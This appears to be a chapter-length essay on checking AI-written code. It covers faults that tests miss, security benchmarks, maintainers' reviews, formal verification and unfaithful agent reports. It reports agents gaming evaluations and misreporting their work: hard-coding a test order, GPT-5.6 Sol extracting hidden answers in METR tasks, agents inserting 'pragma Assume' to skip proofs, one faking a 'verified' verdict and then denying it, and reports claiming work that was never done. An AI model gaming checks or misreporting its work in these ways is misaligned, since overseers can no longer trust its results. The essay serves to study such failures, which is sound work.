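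The port seems to have gone well. Sumner counts 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version but not in the Rust one, and many people used the new version for two months before its full release. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks anyone copying the method needs an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well. Bun also had users who would notice a difference and report it. With these in place, people could judge the new version mostly by its behaviour, because the old program already defined what the new one should do, including in cases nobody had written down.

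The shop could use the same method to move its returns system to another programming language. The method would work less well for a change of policy. If the shop decides that the thirty days start when the last parcel of an order arrives, the old system will give the wrong answer for some of the orders that the change affects, and someone will have to work out the right answers.

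## Defects that leave tested behaviour looking right

A system can pass all its tests and please its users yet contain a serious fault, because some faults show only in conditions that neither the tests nor the users create. A reviewer can see some of these faults at a glance in the code, but a well-chosen test finds others more quickly than reading does.

### Faults that ordinary use doesn't show

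Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once let anyone on the same network read its error log, which could contain sensitive data. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) explains that the program published the log as a static file, and its web server served static files without checking that the visitor had logged in. A test that requests the log and receives it would pass, and the owner, who is entitled to see the log, would notice nothing wrong. A test that requests it without logging in would expose the fault, but someone has to think to test what the system should refuse.

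Reading the code also reveals the defect if the reader learns how the program treats static files. Otherwise, the line that publishes the log looks harmless. Compagna's company, Endor Labs, sells security tools and ranks coding agents on tasks like this one. Of the agents on its leaderboard, only the one using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the feature securely. It had first read the code that handles static files and noted that they bypass the login check.

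Faults of timing between simultaneous operations are harder to catch by testing. Suppose the shop pays refunds like this:

```python
if not order.refunded:
    pay_back(order)
    order.refunded = True
```

A customer who clicks twice may start two copies of this code. If the second copy checks the order before the first has marked it as refunded, the shop pays twice. When `pay_back` takes a fifth of a second, the second click has to arrive within that time, so the fault may appear once in thousands of refunds and not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce it. Tests that make one request at a time will never reveal it. An experienced reader would probably suspect these three lines, though she would have to check whether the database prevents the second payment. A tester can make the fault appear every time by pausing the first copy inside `pay_back` and then starting the second, but somebody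 has to look at the code to know where to pause it.

Code can also give the right answers at a cost that grows too quickly. Suppose the shop uses the pattern `^([A-Z]+)+$` to check that a discount code consists of capital letters. The pattern accepts one or more groups of one or more letters, so the number of ways to fit it to a run of *n* letters is

$$2^{\,n-1}$$

The letters in SUMMER can be grouped in 32 ways, and the program succeeds with the first one it tries. If a customer types thirty letters and then a digit, no grouping works, and many pattern-matching programs try all 536,870,912 of them before rejecting the input, which freezes the page. Few reviewers would question that line unless they had seen the problem before, but a tester who timed the check on increasingly long inputs, including invalid ones, would soon find it.

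AI-written code contains such faults. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), security experts audited 20 failed attempts by each of six coding agents. The failures of one model, Qwen3.8-Max, mostly involved deadlocks (operations that wait for each other forever), patterns like the shop's, and display code whose running time grew with the square of its input's size.

Unusual data can make a program damage what it stores. Compagna describes a fault in the compiler for Vyper, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A statement such as `a = [a[0], a[1]]` reads from an array while overwriting it. If `a` holds only one item, the program should stop with an error, because `a[1]` doesn't exist. But the compiled code stored the new length, two, before it copied the items. The check on `a[1]` passed because it used the new length, so the program could read or overwrite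 memory beyond the array's contents.

Programmers seldom write such statements, so ordinary programs worked. Someone reading the compiler can see the order of the two steps but may not realise that it matters. Fable 5.1 spent about 90 turns reading before it began to write a version without the fault. A tester who thought of putting the same array on both sides would have found the fault with much less effort, and a random program generator such as Csmith might also have found it.

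As with Parnas's two designs, tests can't reveal a structure that makes the next change dangerous. Suppose an agent copies the thirty-day rule into the program that sends reminder emails. Both copies are correct, so every test passes. When the shop extends the window to forty-five days, an engineer changes only the original, and the emails still tell customers that their time is up after thirty days. Before that change, only someone reading the code or a tool that searches it for duplicates could have found the problem.

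Agents make some of these later changes themselves, and the existing code affects how well they do it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports an experiment on C and C++ projects in which every agent wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure. In separate web application tasks, compared with having no surrounding code, agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure and more secure code when it was secure. A weakness that is harmless in its current place can therefore lead to harmful ones later.

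### Patches that passed the tests but not the maintainers

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, often object to duplicated rules and other awkward structure when they review code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared maintainers' judgements of patches with the results of automatic tests. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. An agent receives a report of a problem and edits the code, and the benchmark's tests grade the result.

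For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether each patch came from a person or an agent. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even with this adjustment in the agents' favour, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

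Some rejections were for code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Such flaws may make later changes harder without affecting current users. Other rejections were more serious, because the patch passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the reported problem. Reading the code revealed these faults in behaviour, but better tests could also have caught them.

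The agents used five models that are now old, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so current models may well do better. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The reviewers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they rejected a third of the human patches, which suggests that some of their decisions were matters of taste.

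Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written to validate one particular change may reject other correct solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Security benchmarks measure one kind of hidden fault more directly, by running both functional and security tests on the same solution. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task involves a feature that once had a security flaw, which programmers later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. The agent that produced the most working features,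 which used Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks but passed both kinds of test on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

The agent introduced a flaw that would be almost invisible to users when it rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular toolkit for websites. If an account had no usable password, the new function returned immediately instead of doing the usual slow calculation. The login correctly failed, but measurably faster than for a username that didn't exist, so an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames were real. A test could detect this by comparing the times. Someone reading the code would need to know that the slow calculation was there to hide the difference, or the shortcut would look like a sensible optimization.

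Wu and colleagues built a larger successor in 2026, with 450 tasks in seven languages, and tested six recent agents. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The most secure, which used Claude Fable 5, passed both sets on 25.1%. For four of the models, the researchers repeated the whole benchmark with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional:

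| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

The reminder takes little effort to add and is clearly worth including, but most solutions remained insecure or didn't work. Its effect depended on the kind of flaw. Even without it, the agents produced working, secure code on 34.3% of tasks about memory safety, where the protection is usually a check that careful programmers write anyway. The figure was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks in which the program had to withhold information. In these last two categories, the agent has to work out who may see or do what, because the specification, like the shop's three-line returns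 policy, doesn't cover it.

An agent can test its own work diligently and still miss a flaw. Wu and colleagues describe how the model Kimi-K3 wrote a 207-line importer for files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and finished with 33 checks. The importer passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file specify what kinds of object the program creates, and attackers can exploit that. Someone who knew the library would see the danger in a single line, `new Yaml().load(text)`. Two other models used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

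The researchers chose features that programmers had already got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest of them, so these percentages don't estimate how much AI-written code is insecure in general or show that agents are worse than people. The gap between working and secure code also varies with the task. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on two benchmarks. About 23% of its working solutions were secure when it added features to existing projects, and about 55% when it built web applications from scratch.

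The security tests can also give wrong results. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) notes that BaxBench, an established benchmark, runs only one to four security tests on each application. Some insecure applications pass, and some correct ones fail because a test relies on values not given in the task.

Better tests help when the agent gets the results before its patch is accepted. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), a tool attacked each patch before accepting it and gave the agent any attack that succeeded, for up to five rounds of repair. This raised the share of secure solutions for every model tested and mostly preserved function. Newer models have also improved. On Compagna's version of SusVibes, Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% for function and 37.4% for function and security together. His figures aren't strictly comparable with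 the original SusVibes figures, partly because he removed some overly strict tasks and discounted solutions he judged to be copied or remembered.

### Passing a test without doing the task

A less obvious shortcut than McCarthy's `return true` is to recognise the test's input. An agent asked to fix the shop's thirtieth-day bug could write this:

```python
def accepts(order):
    if order.id == "TEST-30":
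        return True
    return days_since_delivery(order) < RETURN_WINDOW
```

The test passes because it uses order `TEST-30`, but every real customer still hits the old bug. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass may stop at a version like this. Anyone who reads the function will see the special case, and a second test with a different order will expose it.

A badly designed test can pass code without checking how it behaves. Wu and colleagues found that many security tests in the collection they started from inspected the text of the code instead of running it, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. Their experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

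Other shortcuts leave nothing suspicious in the finished code, because the agent gets a correct answer from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues found that agents working on SusVibes frequently searched online for the original fix, and forbade such searches. Compagna also looks for fixes that a model remembers from its training. Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5.1 on security by 46.4% to 41.3% when he counted remembered solutions, but trailed it by 32.4% to 37.4% when he removed them. The second pair of figures is the better guide to how an agent will do on a feature nobody has written before, though a company that wants a secure login page may not care whether the agent remembered the solution.

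METR (2026) had a more extreme version of this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR summarises a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

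The same set of attempts gave three very different results:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Even the lowest could be too high if the model cheated in ways METR didn't detect, or too low if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

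A figure of 270 hours would mean little to someone who didn't know how the model reached it, and the same is true of a coding agent's report that all the tests passed. A team needs to know whether the agent could see or edit the tests. Ideally, the team would also keep a log of what the agent did. Reading the finished code isn't always enough, because a copied answer can look just like one the agent worked out.

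### The Volkswagen emissions tests

Volkswagen's software recognised an official test and changed the car's behaviour to pass it. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes how regulators measured exhaust fumes. A tester put the car on a dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn, and followed a published pattern of speeds. The main American test simulated an urban route of about 11 miles and lasted 31 minutes. Publishing the pattern made the test fair and repeatable, but it also gave manufacturers all the information they needed to write software that could recognise the test.

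Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), of West Virginia University, used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, without having seen the cars' software. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. In September 2015 the American environmental regulator accused Volkswagen of evading its tests. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's funding at about $69,387, a small sum for an investigation that contributed to what Contag and colleagues call the most expensive emissions scandal in history.

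The road measurements showed that the cars broke the limit, but not why. A worn part or a faulty sensor might also raise emissions, so researchers had to examine the program in the engine's control unit to find the cause. In a talk transcribed by Amara, a subtitling site, the independent researcher Felix Domke describes finding a function named "acoustic function". It monitored the car's speed and the engine's running time, among other things, and controlled equipment that reduces emissions. He confirmed what it did by driving his own car through the test pattern while recording data. When the software did not detect a test, it turned off some of the emission controls.

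A reviewer with the source code could have missed this. The function's name suggested that it dealt with noise, and the code alone didn't show what a particular car would do. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the control unit, had written the function and that Volkswagen had switched it on. According to UC San Diego, manufacturers did this by entering specific parameters. To find the deception by reading, a reviewer would have needed the configuration as well as the code, and would have had to ask why an acoustic function controlled emissions. The road test required neither, because it put the car in conditions that the software didn't recognise as a test. The same precaution is sensible with trained models, since some behave differently under evaluation without anyone having programmed them to.

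Once Contag and colleagues knew how the device worked, they wrote a tool to look for it in the control unit's software. The tool searched 926 versions and found 406 potential defeat devices, spread over eight years. To test every version on the road, they would have needed a car running each one.

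## Machine-checked proof and what it leaves unchecked

A test covers only the conditions that a person or tool creates, whereas *formal verification* can cover every input a program's specification permits. An engineer writes the specification, which states what the program must do, in a formal language, and a machine checks a proof that the program does it for all those inputs.

### A proof about one small function

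Suppose the online shop wants to tell customers how many days they have left to return an order. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the function could look like this:

```dafny
method DaysLeft(elapsed: int, window: int) returns (left: int)
  requires elapsed >= 0 && window >= 0
  ensures left >= 0
  ensures elapsed <= window ==> left == window - elapsed
{
  if elapsed <= window { left := window - elapsed; }
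  else { left := 0; }
}
```

The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which limits the permitted inputs: neither number may be negative. The two `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which require that the answer is never negative and that, until the window closes, it equals the window minus the days elapsed. These three lines are the specification, and the part in braces is the code.

The verifier turns the specification and the code into *proof obligations*, statements that must all be true if the code meets the specification. Each branch of the `if` has to satisfy both postconditions. For the first branch, one obligation is that for all whole numbers *e* (days elapsed) and *w* (the window),

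$$e \ge 0,\quad w \ge 0,\quad e \le w \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; w - e \ge 0$$

The verifier passes this to a *solver*, a program that looks for numbers that make the left side true and the right side false. No such numbers exist, because subtracting *e* from both sides of *e* ≤ *w* gives 0 ≤ *w* − *e*. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the verifier marks the obligation as discharged. Once it has discharged all the obligations, the result holds for every pair of non-negative whole numbers, even if nobody has run the function. If an agent had left out the `if` and always subtracted, the solver could have found a counterexample, such as 31 days elapsed and a window of 30, which gives −1.

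Nobody has to trust the author of a machine-checked proof, whereas Hardwig thought that relying on an expert meant trusting the expert's character. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If an agent guesses or cheats and its proof is invalid, a sound checker will reject it.

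The engineer still has to trust the checker and everything else the proof assumes, together called its trusted base. For `DaysLeft`, this includes Dafny's translation of the code into obligations, the solver, the hardware and the compiler, unless the compiler is verified, as much of CompCert is. If unverified code calls the function with a negative number, the guarantee doesn't apply. The trusted base also includes the specification. These three lines require only a non-negative answer once the window has closed, so a version that returned five days left on day forty would also pass.

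### Security software written by agents

Philipp (2026), who works for the German security company secunet, used this method on much larger programs in *The Prover Is the Judge*. Coding agents used SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof, to write encryption routines, software for private networks and secure web connections, and a chat client. They also wrote the specifications, tests and proofs, while a human supervisor chose between approaches and reviewed the results. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, discharged 49,280 proof obligations, although 5,039 of them concern a component that a person wrote.

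That total doesn't show how much of the software's behaviour the proofs cover, because they establish different things for different modules:

| What the proof establishes | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness: the code computes what its specification requires | SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange, the human-written component, the parts that read certificates |
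| No run-time errors: no numbers too big for their storage, no reading outside a list, no use of unset values | Every encryption and signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and all the network protocols |

Proving that a program has no run-time errors is useful. Such a proof could have exposed the number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5, unless the engineers had used Ariane 4's velocity range as the precondition. But an encryption function that always returned zeros could also be free of run-time errors. Philipp states that no protocol in the collection has been proved correct or secure.

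The agents also tried to get round the verifier. While working on ML-KEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes, an agent could not complete some of the proofs. It inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer caught it. Philipp added a rule against this to the agents' instructions, but an agent later used a different setting to exclude code from proof in many places. He couldn't ban that setting because some parts of the code, such as network connections, need it, so someone had to keep checking which code the proofs covered. A text search can find most of these exclusions, but a person has to decide whether each is justified.

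Philipp estimates that agents cut the human time needed for this work by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate comes from a single comparison, which he calls "illustrative only". A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version of one scheme, FrodoKEM, and prove it free of run-time errors. The agents' version took about six hours of supervision, or about twice that if review and preparing the agents' instructions are included. The comparison doesn't cover functional correctness, which is usually harder to prove.

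### How often AI systems succeed

*Vericoding* means giving a language model a formal specification and asking it for both the code and a proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested general-purpose models on those that passed its quality checks. A model usually had five attempts at each task and was given the verifier's error messages after each failure. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to a solver, whereas in Lean the model has to construct more of it. The tasks also differed between languages, so the differences in success rate don't reflect the languages alone.

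Results from 2026 vary widely with the method. In *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), agents eventually proved in Lean that solutions to all 300 programming exercises were correct. They broke each proof into small steps and compiled them as they went, and a typical proof was about 160 lines long. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to add specifications and supporting statements to 500 correct C programs in one pass, with extended reasoning turned off. The verifier could prove the output of the best model, GPT-5.5, for 37% of the programs when the model saw only the code, and for 25% when it also saw the requirement. In one example, the requirement defined a shape step by step, while the code used a short formula. The model that saw only the code copied the formula into the specification, which made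 the proof easy. The model that also saw the requirement wrote a definition closer to it, but the verifier could not connect that definition to the formula. A high proof rate may therefore come from specifications that only repeat the code.

### Faults that passed every proof obligation

Philipp's collection contained a fault of this kind in its software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two computers each calculate encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The standard requires

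$$\text{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \textit{session\_id})$$

where *K* is a secret the two computers share, *H* is a hash of their opening exchange, *X* is a letter that distinguishes one key from another, and ‖ means joining values end to end. The agent swapped *H* and *X*. GNATprove still discharged every obligation, because no formal specification contained the order of the fields. The opening exchange also appeared to work, since it doesn't use the derived keys. The mistake came to light only when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first encrypted message decrypted wrongly. Two copies of the agent's program would have calculated the same wrong keys and understood each other perfectly.

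A second fault was in FrodoKEM, which comes in several sizes. The agent's encoder put two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The encoder caused no run-time errors, so the proofs succeeded. It also passed the official tests for the smallest size, which compare the program's output with published answers. The tests for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

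Philipp writes that proof could not have caught either fault, but this is true only of the specifications the agents had written. If a formal specification had included the order of the SSH fields, the version with the fields swapped would have failed verification. But an agent that had misread the standard might have made the same mistake in the specification and then proved the wrong code correct. Philipp therefore suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications themselves.

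An encryption routine can return correct results and still leak secrets through how long it takes, so timing needs separate checks. Philipp's team used two tools to test whether running time depended on secret data, but these tests are not proofs. The proofs also don't show whether the code will be easy to change. The agent had copied FrodoKEM's logic for each size instead of sharing it, and some comments didn't match the code.

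### How often the formal specification is wrong

Estimates of how often formal specifications misstate the requirement depend on who wrote the specifications and what checks they had already passed. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vericoding benchmark's creators reviewed a sample of their own specifications and judged roughly one in ten to be too weak and about another one in six to be a poor translation of the original task. Careful engineers would probably do better, because language models had translated many of these specifications and the creators deliberately kept some flawed ones in the collection for people who want to study repairs.

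The AUXSPEC specifications had passed stricter checks. A language model wrote them from descriptions of programming exercises, and each passed a set of tests and a review by other models. One of the researchers then compared 300 of them with the original descriptions by hand. That review and the attempts at proof together found 14 specification errors:

| How the error came to light | Errors |
|---|---|
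| Human review alone | 9 |
| Both human review and an attempted proof | 3 |
| An attempted proof alone | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the human review caught, the agents had already proved a theorem about a specification that misstated the exercise. Each specification had two versions, one written for clarity and one that a computer could run on test cases, and the theorem was that the two agreed on every valid input. The agents had derived the second version from the first, so both contained the same misunderstanding. The theorem was true, but it didn't show that either version matched the exercise.

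The reviewer missed two errors that the attempts at proof exposed. One concerned a statement of this form:

$$\forall i,\; i < n \rightarrow A \leftrightarrow B$$

A reader would naturally take it to mean that, for every *i* below *n*, *A* holds exactly when *B* does. Lean instead groups the first arrow with *A*, as (*i* < *n* → *A*) ↔ *B*, so the specification rejected every possible answer. The mistake is easy to miss, and the programmers in Kaufman's experiment spotted only about half of the faulty assertions. Fourteen errors in 300 is just under 5%, but a lone reviewer may have missed others.

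Wang and colleagues also had two people check 100 specifications written by their trained models that had passed the automatic checks. Ten were wrong, always because the precondition omitted a limit on the inputs. This is one of the safer mistakes, because it requires the code to work for more inputs than necessary. It may prevent a correct program from being verified, but it won't cause an incorrect one to be accepted.

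A specification is more dangerous when its author copies a mistake from the code. In their study of C programs, Wang and colleagues also gave models 903 incorrect programs along with the requirements, without warning them that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail, but the researchers' automatic tests classified the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. Depending on the model, between 33 and 83 of the incorrect programs passed verification. With GPT-5.5, 27 of the 33 passed because the specification described the faulty behaviour as intended. This is a good reason to write the specification before the code, or at least to have it written by someone who hasn't seen the code.

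Amster and colleagues built a tool, also called claimcheck, to catch wrong specifications. One model translates the formal specification into English without being given the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. In one test, the requirement was to remove the first item from a list. The specification had the right general form, but the first model described it as keeping everything except the last item, and the second model flagged the difference. If the first model had been given the requirement, it might have described the specification as removing the first item.

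On Dafny specifications, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the 182 faulty ones, all of which had passed Dafny's verifier, and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones. People or programs had planted the faults, so these figures don't show how often real specifications are wrong. If a team had 1,000 specifications and 5% were wrong, roughly the rate in the AUXSPEC review, a tool this accurate would catch about 47 of the 50 wrong ones and raise about 79 false alarms. The team would have to look closely at about 126 specifications instead of 1,000. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the planted faults were in short textbook programs and misunderstandings in real specifications may be subtler.

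### Code and proofs that nobody read

Philipp held in his first project that engineers must still be able to read and explain the code, but in his next one, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), no human read any of the code or the proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, and AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, did the rest.

The agents' task was to remove solvers from the trusted base. If a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can try the numbers. If it answers that none exists, there is nothing to try, and solvers do sometimes give wrong answers. Philipp therefore accepted an answer only if the solver supplied a *certificate*, a list of small steps that another program could check. Suppose a solver claims that no choice of true or false for *x* and *y* satisfies all four of these conditions:

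1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The certificate needs two steps. The first concludes that *x* is true and cites conditions 1 and 2, because if *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y* and condition 2 would forbid it. The second cites that conclusion with conditions 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, condition 3 requires *y* and condition 4 forbids it, so no choice of *x* and *y* meets all four conditions. The checker only has to check each step against what it cites, which makes it much simpler than the solver.

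A checker must accept a certificate only if the problem has no solution. For certificates like this one, that specification takes 26 lines in Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small core that checks every step. The fast version of the checker has 7,677 lines of Rust. Across the project, the specifications for human review were about 5,100 lines, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. For most kinds of certificate, separate agents wrote two checkers and verified them with different tools.

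The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers behind the verification of 20 programs, three of which were the checkers themselves. They also rejected every false certificate in a planned series of attacks. Comparing the checkers with established tools revealed faults in several of those tools. For example, the proof checker drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as base eight, so it reads −010 as −8 and could accept a "proof" that a solvable problem had no solution. These results are strong evidence that people can rely on code nobody has read if it has a short, precise specification and a machine has checked the proof.

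The weaknesses were mostly in the code around the proofs. In one attack, an agent changed the function that prints the verdict so that it could print "verified" for a certificate the checker had rejected. The altered program still passed verification and its tests, because the proof didn't cover the printing. The agent claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. Other attacks showed that agents could alter a protected specification with ordinary text commands, and that tests could pass without checking anything. Philipp closed the gaps the attacks revealed, but the protections run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

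Some of the unread code has no proof, including one of the programs that translate input files for the checkers. When 18 faults were deliberately added to that program, the agents' tests missed 15, including three that could have let false results through. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18. The project relied on such tests, on second versions of some programs and on reviews by other agents, but nearly all the agents used the same model and could miss the same faults. Philipp also acknowledges that the 20 programs came from his own work, that the results describe a single run, and that a wrong specification could still go undetected.

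Even the 26-line specification leaves room for a malicious checker. It forbids accepting a false certificate, but a checker could meet it and still reject valid certificates on a secret signal or send copies of its input to someone else. The agents built no such checker, but a person reviewing the 26 lines would have to notice that they don't forbid these behaviours.

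## Explanations and reviews written by AI

Philipp relied on machine-checked proofs and short specifications he could read. Most teams have neither, so they ask an AI system to read the code and describe it in English. Suppose an agent changes the online shop's returns page and gives the engineer this summary: "The site now accepts returns on day thirty, and all tests pass." The engineer can also ask it, for example, how the site treats a parcel that arrives at eleven at night, or have another agent review the change and list its faults. The summary may be wrong about what the agent did, and the answer may be wrong about how the code works. The list may leave out the worst fault even if every item on it is correct.

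If the engineer accepts any of these without checking, he is relying on the agent much as the manager relies on him, and he needs some reason to think it is right.

### Whether a summary matches the change

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents. The researchers scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code, whether the agent had changed the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether its wording suited the type of task. Only 406 descriptions (1.7%) matched badly, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The score is a rough guide, because in a sample the researchers labelled by hand, about 74% of the descriptions it flagged were misleading, and it flagged only 55% of the misleading ones.

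The researchers also classified 432 descriptions they had judged at least partly inconsistent with the code. In 45% of them, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22% it left out significant changes. Some of the false claims probably came from abandoned attempts, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which take seconds to spot.

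False statements about behaviour are harder to spot, and a score like this would not detect them. If the agent wrote that the shop counts 24-hour periods when the code counts midnights, the length, file types and wording would all look right. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were about as close in meaning to their changes as people's were, with average similarity on one measure of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. But a true and a false sentence about counting days would probably get similar scores, because they are about the same thing. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which also measured similarity, found that agents were better than people at describing single commits but worse at summarising whole pull requests.

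Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked agents' claims one at a time. They used recorded conversations between developers and agents working on public projects, and compared 435 of the agents' reports with logs of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported. This rate is much higher than Gong's partly because the reports contained nearly six checkable claims each, and a single bad claim was enough for a report to be counted. The claims covered test results and deployments as well as code. The researchers say the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for agents in general.

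In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69% overstated how far the work had succeeded. The agents had usually done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another reduced the output of a code-checking tool to a line with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean", but the line showed only that the tool had run, and a later check found an error.

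Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work and found nine reports that conflicted with the records. In all nine, the agent claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. In one of the false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol described its final program's output in two test cases, although it had never run that version.

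Pretence that looks deliberate is rarer, at least on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test of 14 combinations of model and tool on small coding tasks, each with a shortcut that would make the job look finished. In 12 attempts, most combinations never claimed success after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice. These tasks were much simpler than the work in Yang's conversations, where an agent could finish one step and mistake it for the whole job.

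### Answers about how the code works

To answer the question about late parcels, an agent can read `days_since_delivery`, search for everything that calls it and run it on a few dates. Agents are good at this sort of work. *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) tested six agents on editing artificial programs of increasing size. The agents remained nearly perfect on most tasks, even when they had to search or change up to 200 functions, because they wrote short scripts to do the searching and tracing.

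The agents struggled when they couldn't use a script to work out the answer. In one task, they received two blocks of calculations that were mostly equivalent but had different variable names and rearranged arithmetic. They had to move the shared logic to one place and keep only the real differences separate. Accuracy fell as the blocks grew longer. The edited code still behaved correctly in more than 90% of cases, but the agents often kept too much of it separate because they hadn't isolated the few lines that differed. Giving the variables matching names helped most, which suggests that the agents relied on names as a guide to meaning.

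This experiment measured edits to artificial code, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations. But the shop's engineer might ask the agent a similar question, such as whether the returns page and the reminder emails apply the same thirty-day rule. If the two pieces of code look different, it would be safer to have the agent run both on the same dates than to accept what it concludes from reading them.

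Agents also present guesses about causes as facts. In one of Yang's cases, a program played no sound, and an assistant agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The main agent then reported that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although nobody had tested it separately from the components around it. An engineer who believed this might have replaced a working component.

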